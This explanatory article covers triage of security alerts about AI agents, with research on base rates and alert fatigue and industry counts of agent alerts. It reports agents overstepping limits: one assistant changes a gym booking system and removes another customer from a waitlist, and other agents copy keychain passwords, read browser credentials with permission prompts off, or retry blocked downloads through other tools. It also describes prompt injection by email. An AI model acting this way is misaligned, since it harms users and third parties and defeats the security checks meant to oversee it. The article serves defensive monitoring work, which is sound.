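# Triage of security alerts about AI agents: info-only, attack attempt or active attack

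## Alerts about AI agents and the three ways to route them

Alert triage means deciding who should look at each security warning, how soon, and whether anything has to stop in the meantime. Many organisations now run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, and the software that monitors these agents also raises warnings. An attack and a harmless change in an agent's behaviour can produce the same warning, so somebody has to choose a response before knowing which one caused it.

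*How to Triage an AI Agent Execution Graph* (Ben Naim, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. An engineer receives an alert at 2:14 a.m. An agent has made seven tool calls (requests to programs, databases or services) and then connected to a domain that is not on its list of approved destinations. The engineer can see the whole sequence on the screen and has about thirty seconds to decide whether to record the event and go back to sleep, have someone investigate, or page the person who leads the response to incidents. Ben Naim works for ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents.

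### Where an alert about an agent comes from

The engineer is doing the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, judges alerts and responds to attacks. In larger SOCs, first-line analysts sort the incoming alerts, more senior colleagues investigate those passed on to them, and a third group hunts for intruders who have triggered no alert. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, separate all of this work from detection, in which software reads raw logs and produces the alerts that triage sorts.

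Detection software works in one of two ways, which Axelsson described in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signature detection looks for patterns already marked as hostile, so it misses new kinds of attack. Anomaly detection looks for behavior that is unusual for a particular user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags a good deal of harmless new behavior. The alert at 2:14 is an anomaly alert, because the agent did something outside its usual range.

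Unfamiliar behavior by an AI agent is weak evidence of an attack. An agent has its own credentials and some freedom to choose its steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, points out that agents are meant to run without continuous human intervention and that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. This happens because the model's output is partly random and its context changes. A payroll program that suddenly contacts a new server is suspicious for that reason alone, but an agent may do the same because a customer asked it an unusual question.

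To judge whether an agent's behaviour is new, a SOC needs a baseline, which is a record of what that agent normally does. *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) builds one from the tools the agent calls and their order, the data it reads and writes, and the credentials, computing power and network capacity it uses. Behaviour outside the baseline is a deviation, whatever its cause.

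Deployment events often cause these alerts. A deployment event is a recorded change to the agent, such as a new model version, prompt, tool, permission or software image (the packaged program that the servers run). Hirschberg (2026) notes in *How to Tell If Your AI Agent Has Been Compromised* that a new outbound connection may be carrying stolen data, or may come from the agent using a tool added in last week's release.

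### The three tiers

In April 2026 ARMO published Ben Naim's scheme for routing such alerts. It has three tiers, each with its own first action:

- Info-only: unusual but legitimate behaviour. Record it and review it in working hours.
- Attack attempt: hostile probing that has not yet succeeded. Investigate at once, without paging.
- Active attack: a completed crossing of a boundary. Page the incident commander, contain the agent (isolate it or revoke its credentials, for example) and trace what it reached.

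The alert at 2:14 could be info-only, an attack attempt or an active attack. It is info-only if a release the previous afternoon gave the agent a currency-conversion tool and nobody added the tool's domain to the approved list. The engineer makes a note, and a colleague corrects the list in the morning. It is an attack attempt if the network refused the connection and the agent had spent the past hour trying one unfamiliar address after another. Someone should look into that now, although no data has left. It is an active attack if the connection went through and carried customer records. In that case, the engineer pages the commander and cuts the agent off before anyone investigates how it happened.

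Ben Naim says the tiers do not measure severity. A clumsy first probe, for example, may have done no damage, yet it calls for immediate investigation.

Sorting alerts by the response they need predates ARMO's scheme. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's 2016 book on running large services, divides alerts into tickets, emails and pages, and includes a question for engineers about whether the action "could wait until morning". Under its guidance, engineers should never raise an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security audits. Alerts about an agent's deviation often show nothing more than that, so they need to go somewhere other than a pager. ARMO added the link between the response and the agent's own baseline. ARMO's article reports no test of how often the scheme routes alerts correctly, or of whether engineers can apply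 it in thirty seconds.

### Four labels for what an alert turned out to be

A tier is the engineer's decision about what to do next, made before the facts are known. SOC researchers had separate terms for what an alert turned out to be before ARMO's scheme for agents appeared. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of network alerts at one research centre, uses four such labels. The examples with agents below are invented.

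| Label | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker broke in or caused damage | Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send customer records to a stranger |
| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | The same email arrives, but the network refuses the connection |
| Benign trigger | The alert fired correctly, on activity with a legitimate explanation | The agent contacts an unlisted domain because a new release requires it |
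| False positive | The alert wrongly identified harmless activity as an attack | The detector misreads an approved address and reports it as unlisted |

(Text placed in an agent's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions, like the email in the first two rows, goes by the name of prompt injection.)

People often confuse the last two rows. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and found that most of the alarms practitioners called false positives were benign triggers. A typical example is a correct warning about an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system depends on it. Only false positives require fixing the detector. With a benign trigger, the detector was missing information about the organisation, such as last week's release. Among agent alerts, benign triggers are probably much more common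 than false positives, since an alert that reports only "this agent has not done this before" will usually be correct about that.

"Attack attempt" is the name of both a label and a tier, and its meaning differs slightly between them. Yang and colleagues use it for an attack that has already failed; nearly all the attempts they counted were network scans that a router had blocked automatically. Ben Naim uses it when the outcome is still open, which is the reason to investigate immediately. Earlier researchers had called alerts about failed attacks "irrelevant positives". Alahmadi and colleagues still distinguish these alerts from benign triggers because malicious activity caused them.

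Some agent alerts fit none of the four labels. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant whose user wanted gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, the agent could not undo it, and there was no attacker. Such cases could be called unsafe use, meaning agent behaviour that exposes an organisation to risk although nobody is attacking it. Ben Naim expects an agent that merely misbehaves to stay within its baseline, but the gym case makes that hard to rely on. Because the changes took effect, an organisation whose own agent did the same would have good reason to stop it first, even if it did not consider the incident an attack.

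### Why most alerts are harmless even when the detector is good

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks. When it is very low, most alerts are about harmless activity, even if the detector is accurate. Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000.

Take an invented company whose agents run 100,000 sessions a day, a session being one task from start to finish. Attackers have compromised 10 of them. The detector catches 99% of the compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. On an average day the sessions divide like this:

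| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised sessions | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Healthy sessions | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| All sessions | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

The SOC receives about 1,010 alerts, of which about 10 are real. In technical terms the detector's sensitivity (the share of real attacks that it flags) is 99%, while its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real attacks) is just under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

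P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ P(alert) = 0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ 0.010098 ≈ 0.0098

Axelsson introduces the effect with a medical test that has these same rates, and notes that the answer usually surprises people. They hear "99% accurate" and forget how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy. The 1%, like Axelsson's "false alarm rate", covers every alert on a healthy session, so it includes benign triggers as well as false positives in the narrow sense.

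The table also shows that improvement would have to come from reducing wrong flags. A detector that caught every compromised session would add only one real alert every ten days. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to about 0.01%. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion from an imagined office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that misses nothing can wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms are real.

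All these figures are assumptions, and changing them changes the result. With 100 compromised sessions a day instead of 10, precision in the invented company rises to about 9%. But the little measurement that exists also suggests that few alerts belong to true attacks. In the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, the share was 0.01%.

Triage starts with a higher proportion of real attacks than detection does. In the example, about one in 100 flagged sessions is compromised, compared with one in 10,000 of all sessions. Suppose a second check cleared 95% of the harmless alerts and, optimistically, none of the real ones. About 50 harmless alerts and 10 real ones would remain, few enough for a small team to read. Comparing alerts with the record of deployment events could serve as this check.

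### Alert fatigue and the need for a middle tier

Without a second check, spending ten minutes on each of 1,010 alerts takes 168 hours, so 21 analysts would have to work eight-hour shifts every day to find ten attacks. Analysts who face a queue like this develop alert fatigue. They stop giving each alert proper attention, and their judgment gets worse. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities that a SOC can measure: the share of harmless alerts that analysts mistake for attacks, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds what the SOC can tolerate.

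It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. These suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Google's engineers report that when people are paged too often, they second-guess, skim or ignore the pages, sometimes including a real one.

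If a SOC could only ignore an alert or page someone, paging for every unclear case would exhaust the people on call, while ignoring those cases would discard warnings. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, the attacker had scanned the network on five separate days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert. The attack-attempt tier is for warnings like these, which justify an hour of someone's attention but not a phone call at night.

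Ben Naim argues that the "investigate at once, without paging" tier is possible only if the engineer can find out whether the agent has done something similar before. ARMO sells a product that keeps such records, but the reasoning holds without the product, because someone with no baseline can't tell an agent under attack from one doing a new task. The tier also assumes that someone is awake and on duty.

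A middle channel can also receive more alerts than a team can handle. The Google team that ran the Bigtable database once got emails about approaching problems and pages about actual ones. There were so many of both that the engineers often missed the problems that affected users. They did not have time to diagnose the email alerts and eventually turned them off.

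## Alert fatigue among security analysts

Most research on alert fatigue concerns people who monitor networks, servers and user accounts, and none of the studies below tested alerts about AI agents. The usual explanation of the problem is that large numbers of mostly harmless alerts wear analysts down until someone overlooks a real attack. Researchers have documented the volume of harmless alerts much better than the missed attacks that are supposed to result.

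### Four years of alerts at one research centre

Yang and colleagues studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a SOC of nine people. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap in the records in late 2020. It averaged about 135,000 alerts a day before the gap, partly because a botnet was scanning the network heavily in 2018, and about 25,000 a day after it. By then the SOC had a router that automatically blocked suspicious addresses, which dealt with 45% of the alerts and left nearly 13,800 a day. If all nine members had spent an eight-hour shift every day only reading alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each.

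Other organisations have similar trouble. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from just one of several security tools at a company.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share | How the researchers identified it |
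|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | They matched alerts to the SOC's reports on successful attacks |
| Attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | The router had blocked the source, and they knew of no harmless cause |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | Two SOC analysts helped them write rules for known harmless causes |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | They found no explanation they could be confident of |

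The count of benign triggers is a minimum, because the researchers included only cases with clear evidence. About 2.7 million came from outside firms hired to test the centre's defences. Another 1.4 million arose because the centre hosted websites for partner organisations, which the detector flagged as a sign of compromise. But 2.6 million were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something, and it is debatable whether these count as benign triggers. Excluding them could lower the share of benign triggers to about 31%.

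Poor record-keeping made the sorting harder. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the router and never documented.

The 0.01% figure for true attacks depends heavily on how many alerts a few attacks happened to trigger. A single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The other two successful attacks in the period produced 12 alerts and one alert. Without the database incident, about one in 1.1 million alerts would have been tied to a true attack, instead of one in 13,000. The figure also leaves out any undiscovered attacks, whose alerts would be among the unknowns.

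Four of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC confirmed between 2018 and 2022 were undetectable from the network alerts, so a less crowded queue would not have helped with them. In all four, the attacker took over a user's account and then leaked credentials, stole data, sent phishing emails or mined cryptocurrency. The account owners reported two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the rest.

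These data cover one source of alerts at one SOC, on a research network deliberately open to connections from all over the world. Proportions elsewhere can be very different. When Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, one reported that about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. Both figures cover only alerts that someone chose to investigate, so the share of real threats among all the alerts the detector produced should be lower.

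### What analysts mean by a false positive

Surprisingly, given volumes like these, 15 of the 18 SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) said that false positives were not a major issue for them. One of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers disagreed. A much more common complaint, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that the SOC did not know what devices were on the network.

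In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey of 20 practitioners, by contrast, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The researchers conducted their interviews partly to resolve this contradiction, which they explained by distinguishing false positives from benign triggers. An analyst who uses "false positive" only for a detector's mistakes can truthfully call false positives a minor problem while spending most of the day closing correct alerts about harmless activity.

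That is probably part of the answer, but the two groups also worked in different kinds of SOC. Thirteen of the 18 people Kokulu and colleagues interviewed protected their own organisation. Five of the seven SOCs in the later study sold monitoring to customers, and an outside provider is less likely to hear about a change on the customer's side.

The interviews include examples of both kinds of alert. One SOC had a customer that sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. These alarms were false positives because the detector misread an innocent phrase. At another SOC, analysts saw a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desks could not explain. They eventually learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. This was a benign trigger because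 the detector was right that the traffic was unusual. It is the closest parallel in these studies to an agent alert that follows an unannounced release.

How common each kind is remains uncertain. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. Their finding that most "false positives" are benign triggers comes from interviews rather than a count of alerts. Yang and colleagues' count supports that finding, at least for one SOC, but they had no separate category for the detector's mistakes, so any such alerts would be among the unknowns.

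The interviewees also described pressure to pass alerts on. An engineer at a monitoring provider said most analysts were afraid of not telling the customer about something, so they raised a lot of alarms.

### An experiment with two false-alarm rates

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how a higher share of false alarms affects people's decisions. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two security courses, and discarded the data of one who failed an attention check.

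Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities in less time than anyone could travel between them. The screen listed the cities, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make a login seem to come from somewhere else. A playbook explained how to weigh these clues. Participants could escalate an alarm, dismiss it or answer "I don't know". In one group, 25 of the 50 alarms (50%) were false, and in the other, 43 (86%) were. Nobody told the participants these proportions or whether their answers were right.

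| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks escalated (sensitivity) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real (precision) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of all decisions that were correct | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Minutes to finish | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. If false alarms take longer to judge than real ones, this group could have been slower even if it worked the same way as the other. But to explain the whole difference, a false alarm would have to take about 24 seconds and a real one about 8. Layman and Roden left the comparison of false and real alarms for later work.

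The fall in precision looks like a collapse in judgement, and the paper's abstract calls it "47% lower", meaning 47 percentage points. Most of it is the base-rate effect. Suppose a participant escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. With 25 of each, that person escalates 20 real attacks and 5 false alarms, which gives the first group's precision of 0.80. With 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, the same person escalates on average 5.6 and 8.6:

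precision = 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 8.6) ≈ 0.39

The result is the same for any pair of rates that gives 0.80 in the first group. So precision would have dropped to about 0.39 even if people's judgement had stayed the same. Only the remaining drop, from 0.39 to 0.33, could reflect a change in how they decided, and even that is doubtful because the second group's mean precision was 0.42, slightly above the predicted 0.39.

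Layman and Roden offer two other explanations for the fall in precision. People in the second group may have seen too few real attacks to learn to recognise them, or they may have escalated doubtful cases to be safe, as one participant reported doing. Either may have happened, but the precision figures are hardly evidence for it. Whatever the reason, senior analysts would receive about two false cases for every genuine one. This comes mainly from the mix of alarms, so a SOC would gain more from removing harmless ones before anyone reads them than from telling analysts to be more careful.

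Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The medians were close, but the means were 0.78 and 0.69, and with about 25 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. The groups also did not differ significantly on a standard workload questionnaire, and average frustration was slightly lower in the group with more false alarms. But every session lasted less than an hour, and an analyst who has read false alarms for eight hours, or for two years, may respond quite differently.

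### When attacks are very rare

In Layman and Roden's harder condition, 14% of the alarms were real, which is higher than most of the figures above. Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018) tested attack rates of 1%, 5% and 20% in simulated office work, where participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

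Psychologists call this the prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Layman and Roden suggest that they may have seen no clear drop in sensitivity because their alarms never became rare enough for this effect to appear. Sawyer and Hancock's participants handled ordinary email, whereas a SOC analyst looks at events that a detector has already flagged. At the 1% rate, each participant also saw only three attacks. Neither experiment came near the 0.01% in Yang and colleagues' data, so we can only guess how many attacks a person would miss at that rate.

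Sawyer and Hancock conclude that when software stops most attacks before anyone sees them, the remaining ones become rarer and people get worse at catching them. Removing harmless alerts has the opposite effect, because it raises the proportion of real attacks in the queue. The router in Illinois did both, since the alerts it handled included attack attempts and benign triggers. This is another reason for a SOC that watches agents to remove alerts that a recorded release explains.

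### Measuring fatigue in working SOCs

Experiments of this length can't show whether analysts tire over a working day. To find out, a SOC would have to measure its own staff, for instance by the three quantities Ndichu and colleagues use to define fatigue: harmless alerts mistaken for attacks, alerts left undecided, and accuracy lost over a shift. The first two can also have other causes. Analysts may escalate harmless alerts because the evidence is ambiguous or because they fear blame, and an understaffed SOC will leave alerts unread even when its analysts aren't tired. Only the loss of accuracy over a shift matches what most people mean by fatigue.

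#### Analysts' errors on real alerts

A small field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), measured how often analysts mistake harmless alerts for attacks. The researchers gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC's past alerts, their usual tools and 30 minutes. Two cases were real threats (a computer trying to reach an attacker's server and a malicious script), and the other four were harmless. The analysts mistook a harmless case for an attack in 5 of 48 decisions, or about 10%. They recognised the real threats in 19 of 24 decisions, dismissed them in four and gave no answer in one. Overall they were right 83% of the time. The labels are open to some doubt because a footnote in the paper describes one of the harmless cases as a true alarm.

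These analysts had not just worked a long shift with thousands of alerts, yet they failed to recognise about a fifth of the real threats, so errors of this size can occur without fatigue. Attributing a missed attack to fatigue would require knowing how often the same analysts miss attacks when they are rested.

The analysts were much worse at giving reasons. They gave a valid explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. Eleven of the 12 correctly judged some traffic from a software developer to be harmless, but only one could say why, and some admitted that it had just felt normal. They did best on a routine scan for security weaknesses. All 12 judged it correctly, and eight explained it properly, using the scanner's identifier and its entry in the company's database of equipment. In other cases, several complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database.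 When an analyst closes an alert, a colleague who reviews the decision later has only the stated reason to check. The scan result suggests that a SOC could make harmless agent alerts easier to close by putting the explanation in a record that analysts can find quickly.

#### Unread alerts and tired analysts

There is little or no data on undecided alerts or on analysts' accuracy over a shift. At 19 seconds per alert in Illinois, many alerts probably received no individual decision, but Yang and colleagues did not report how many. Analysts can also dismiss similar alerts in bulk, which makes it hard to say when an alert counts as investigated.

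Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues and reports from practitioners as evidence that accuracy declines over a shift, but they cite no measurement of the decline. Only nine of the 87 core studies in their survey used real SOC alerts or a system in actual use, and the survey describes measuring the three quantities under realistic conditions as an open challenge.

Even the time that analysts spend on alerts is hard to measure. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the economics of language models in security work, notes that there is no standard measure of analysts' effort. Industry figures mostly record the time from an alert to a response, which includes any time the alert waited in a queue. The study therefore uses estimates based on experience, which senior SOC staff reviewed. Layman and Roden's result is cleaner, but it comes from volunteers who spent about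 20 seconds on each alarm.

### What industry surveys asked

Industry surveys have far more respondents than any of these studies, but they record opinions, and the companies that pay for them often sell a remedy. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, describes false positives as the leading operational burden. Stamus Networks, one of the survey's sponsors, reports that 73% of organisations named false positives as their top challenge in detection, a figure that is often quoted, and that more than 60% encountered them frequently or very frequently.

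People sometimes misquote the 73% as the share of alerts that are false. An organisation where one alert in ten is false could be among the 73% if it has no bigger problem, and one where nearly all are false could be outside it. Analysts also use "false positive" loosely, so many respondents were probably including benign triggers.

A second SANS survey from the same year, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), also reports a figure of 73%, but for the share of organisations that let SOC staff work remotely at least some of the time. It found that 62% of SOC professionals think their employer does too little to keep good people, and that staff most commonly stay for three to five years. These two figures are sometimes relevant to discussions of burnout, but staff leave for many reasons, including better pay, and neither figure isolates the effect of alerts.

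Survey answers also depend on the question. Splunk, which sells software to SOCs, found that 59% of its respondents had too many alerts and 55% had too many false positives, according to Security MEA's *Splunk Highlights The Critical Need for Connected Security Operations*. When SANS asked 69 security executives in 2026 to name their single biggest barrier, lack of visibility across the organisation ranked above staffing and automation, according to Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge*. Only 24%, or about 17 people, gave that answer, but it fits what Kokulu and colleagues heard seven years earlier. Poor visibility and excess alerts are also related, since an analyst who cannot see what changed has no quick way to close a harmless alert.

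### Whether fatigue makes analysts miss attacks

Security researchers often treat it as settled that analysts overwhelmed by false alerts tend to miss real attacks. Uetz and colleagues, for example, make this claim, but they tested ways of ranking alerts on eight sets of recorded data, without involving analysts, and say only that better ranking may reduce fatigue.

The standard example of alert fatigue is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A $1.6 million malware detector that the company had recently installed raised an alarm. A SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team might have been sceptical of the new tool. Kokulu and colleagues say that the reasons are unknown. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but so are poor communication between the two sites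 and confusion over who should act.

The attacks in Illinois give the theory little support. In the seven cases where the network monitor raised relevant alerts, those alerts led the SOC to the attack. In one of them, the monitor raised a single relevant alert on a day with nearly 25,000 others, and the SOC still found that someone was using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. But this evidence has a serious gap, because the SOC's list of attacks would not include one that raised an alert everyone ignored and that nobody ever discovered. Such attacks would best demonstrate the harm of fatigue.

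Delays are easier to see. In the database break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, two minutes after the attacker got in. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11, after the server had set off about 1,100 alerts. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the SOC's older records. Attacks began more often outside working hours, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. The SOC was open around the clock but had fewer people at night, which could account for the delay even if no one on duty was fatigued. Adding another person to the night shift might therefore have helped more than having fewer alerts to review.

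A better test would plant realistic attacks in a working queue and compare how often the same analysts catch them early and late in a shift, or in quiet and busy weeks. Until someone does that, the firmer reasons for a SOC to cut harmless alerts are that analysts do receive a lot of alerts, at least half of those in Illinois had causes other than a successful attack, and people in a controlled experiment worked more slowly when more of their alarms were false. Nobody knows yet how many missed attacks this would prevent.

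## What agent alerts have turned out to be

In 2026, several security companies published figures on alerts about AI agents. Nearly all of these alerts came from legitimate work. Most were about coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on an employee's computer.

### Intezer's count of 73,000 alerts

The largest count comes from Intezer, which sells software that triages alerts automatically. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer sorted these by the activity behind them. The alert counts below are calculated from its rounded percentages.

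| Category | Share | Alerts (approximate) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | Legitimate activity set off a rule that predates AI agents |
| Unsafe use | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent exposed the organisation to risk, with no attacker involved |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | An attacker got in or was running an operation |

The real attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. One cited a supposed contract with Anthropic to justify a large payment, and another invited people to an "OpenAI Partner Summit". None of the attacks was a compromise through an organisation's own agent, and no agent triggered these alerts, so Intezer found no attacks in the behaviour of agents themselves.

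Fishbein's examples of attacks also include a case that seems misclassified. Cursor copied the contents of a Windows process's memory, a known way of stealing passwords, but apparently did so while trying to fix a bug, which is unsafe use by Fishbein's own definitions. The data contains only about 15 real attacks, so a few debatable classifications like this could noticeably change the 0.02% figure.

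The main unsafe use was running an agent set to act without asking for permission. In other cases, an agent opened a tunnel from an employee's computer to the public internet, or copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed one login token. Fishbein thinks these alerts deserve the most attention.

Fishbein uses "noise" for both benign triggers and false positives and does not separate them. Some alerts were plainly false positives, such as the "Ransomware Operations detected" alert set off by the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program. For the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign.

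The number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times its earlier level. Fishbein gives the same figure for the rise in their share of all alerts, but both can be right only if the total number of alerts stayed level. If the figure refers to the number of AI-related alerts, part of the rise may have come from customers Intezer added during the study. The article also mentions an 18-fold rise over six months, which may include months when Intezer's reporting was less consistent. Growth was probably fast by any of these measures, but it is hard to say how fast for a typical organisation.

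### How Intezer's software handled the alerts

Without human help, Intezer's software classified the activity in each alert as benign, suspicious or malicious, then closed the alert, flagged it for follow-up or escalated it to a person. It classified 79.8% of the AI-related alerts as benign. Of all the AI-related alerts, it closed 81.7%, flagged 12.9% and escalated 5.4%, or about 3,900.

These figures don't match the sorting by cause. Intezer classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise, so its software must have called legitimate activity suspicious or malicious in at least 14.3% of all the alerts. The software also closed more alerts than it judged benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, despite a worse verdict. There may be a good reason, such as a customer's instruction to ignore a known tool, but Fishbein does not give one. About as many alerts reached a person (5.4%)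 as were unsafe use (5.8%), but Fishbein does not say whether they were the same alerts.

One rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" verdicts. The rule reported that an intruder was copying tools between computers because Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, had run. A developer's coding agent was using it to set up a command-line environment. A SOC that counted only critical alerts would have seen a serious and growing problem, even though more than half of those alerts came from one error that an engineer could fix once.

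Severity labels can also be too low. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that, in a separate analysis of more than 25 million alerts of all kinds, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labeled low-severity or informational.

### Which rules fired on coding agents

Intezer's categories give little detail about what the agents were doing. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives more, using seven days of data from June 2026. Sophos, which sells security software that watches and blocks activity on computers, examined the rules that agents triggered on Windows machines. It counted affected machines rather than individual alerts.

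Credential access, meaning attempts to get at stored passwords or login tokens, made up 56.2% of the blocked activity. Another 28.8% was execution, meaning suspicious ways of running commands. Sophos also has rules that record activity without blocking it, whose largest categories were evasion of defences (38.5%) and communication of the kind attackers use to control a machine (34.0%).

Credential access probably ranked first among the blocks because coding agents often operate web browsers. To use a website as the employee, an agent needs the employee's login, which the browser stores in encrypted form. GStack, a popular add-on for agents, has a browsing function that decrypts this data with PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. Thieves steal logins the same way, so Sophos has a rule that blocks the technique, and that rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential blocks. These alerts were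 benign triggers, since the decryption was real but not malicious.

Other blocks had less obvious explanations. In one case, Claude Code shut down the browser and ran a script that read its stored logins. A command launched through Claude also listed the credentials saved in Windows. Someone had started the agent with its permission prompts switched off. Sophos says this activity would be enough to get an analyst on a call. In another case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, where it would have run at every login. Sophos blocked the attempt but could not establish what the script was for.

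One agent, Codex, kept trying to download the genuine Python installer from python.org after Sophos blocked it. It first used certutil, a Windows program for managing security certificates that can also download files. Sophos blocked the command. One second later Codex tried again, saving the file to a different place, and Sophos blocked that too. About ten minutes later Codex tried several more variations, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows program, and Sophos blocked that as well.

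Attackers often download their tools with certutil and bitsadmin because both are already on the machine. According to Sophos, switching methods after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script. A series of blocked attempts can therefore look exactly like hostile probing even when an agent is only trying to finish its task. In this case, the download address was much better evidence than the number of attempts.

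Sophos published percentages without totals. Its percentages for blocked activity could come from a total as low as 73 or from a much larger one. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass. It shows which harmless actions set off alerts, but not how common those actions are.

### Why older rules fire on agents

Engineers wrote many of these rules to flag techniques that intruders use often and employees rarely use. One Sophos rule, more than five years old, looks for PowerShell commands that attackers have disguised with particular text formatting. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting for ordinary tasks, and Sophos has adjusted the rule.

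In an invented example, intruders break into 10 of a company's computers in a year and use certutil to download their tools on all of them. Administrators use it for legitimate downloads on 10 others. A rule that flags these downloads has a precision of 50%, because 10 of the 20 computers it flags have been broken into. Then developers install coding agents, which use certutil for downloads on another 500 computers. The rule still catches all 10 break-ins, but it now flags 520 computers, so its precision falls to about 2%.

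A second problem is that a coding agent runs commands with the employee's credentials, so its actions appear in the logs as the employee's. Analysts used to ask employees whether they had run a suspicious command, and a "no" strongly suggested that someone else had taken over the machine. Now, as Fishbein points out, the employee may not know what the agent did.

Behaviour alone may not even reveal whether an agent was involved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or miss both. The paper's own detector, built to find unapproved agents, could tell them apart because the agent was contacting a language model. This identifies the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent is following its user's instructions or an attacker's.

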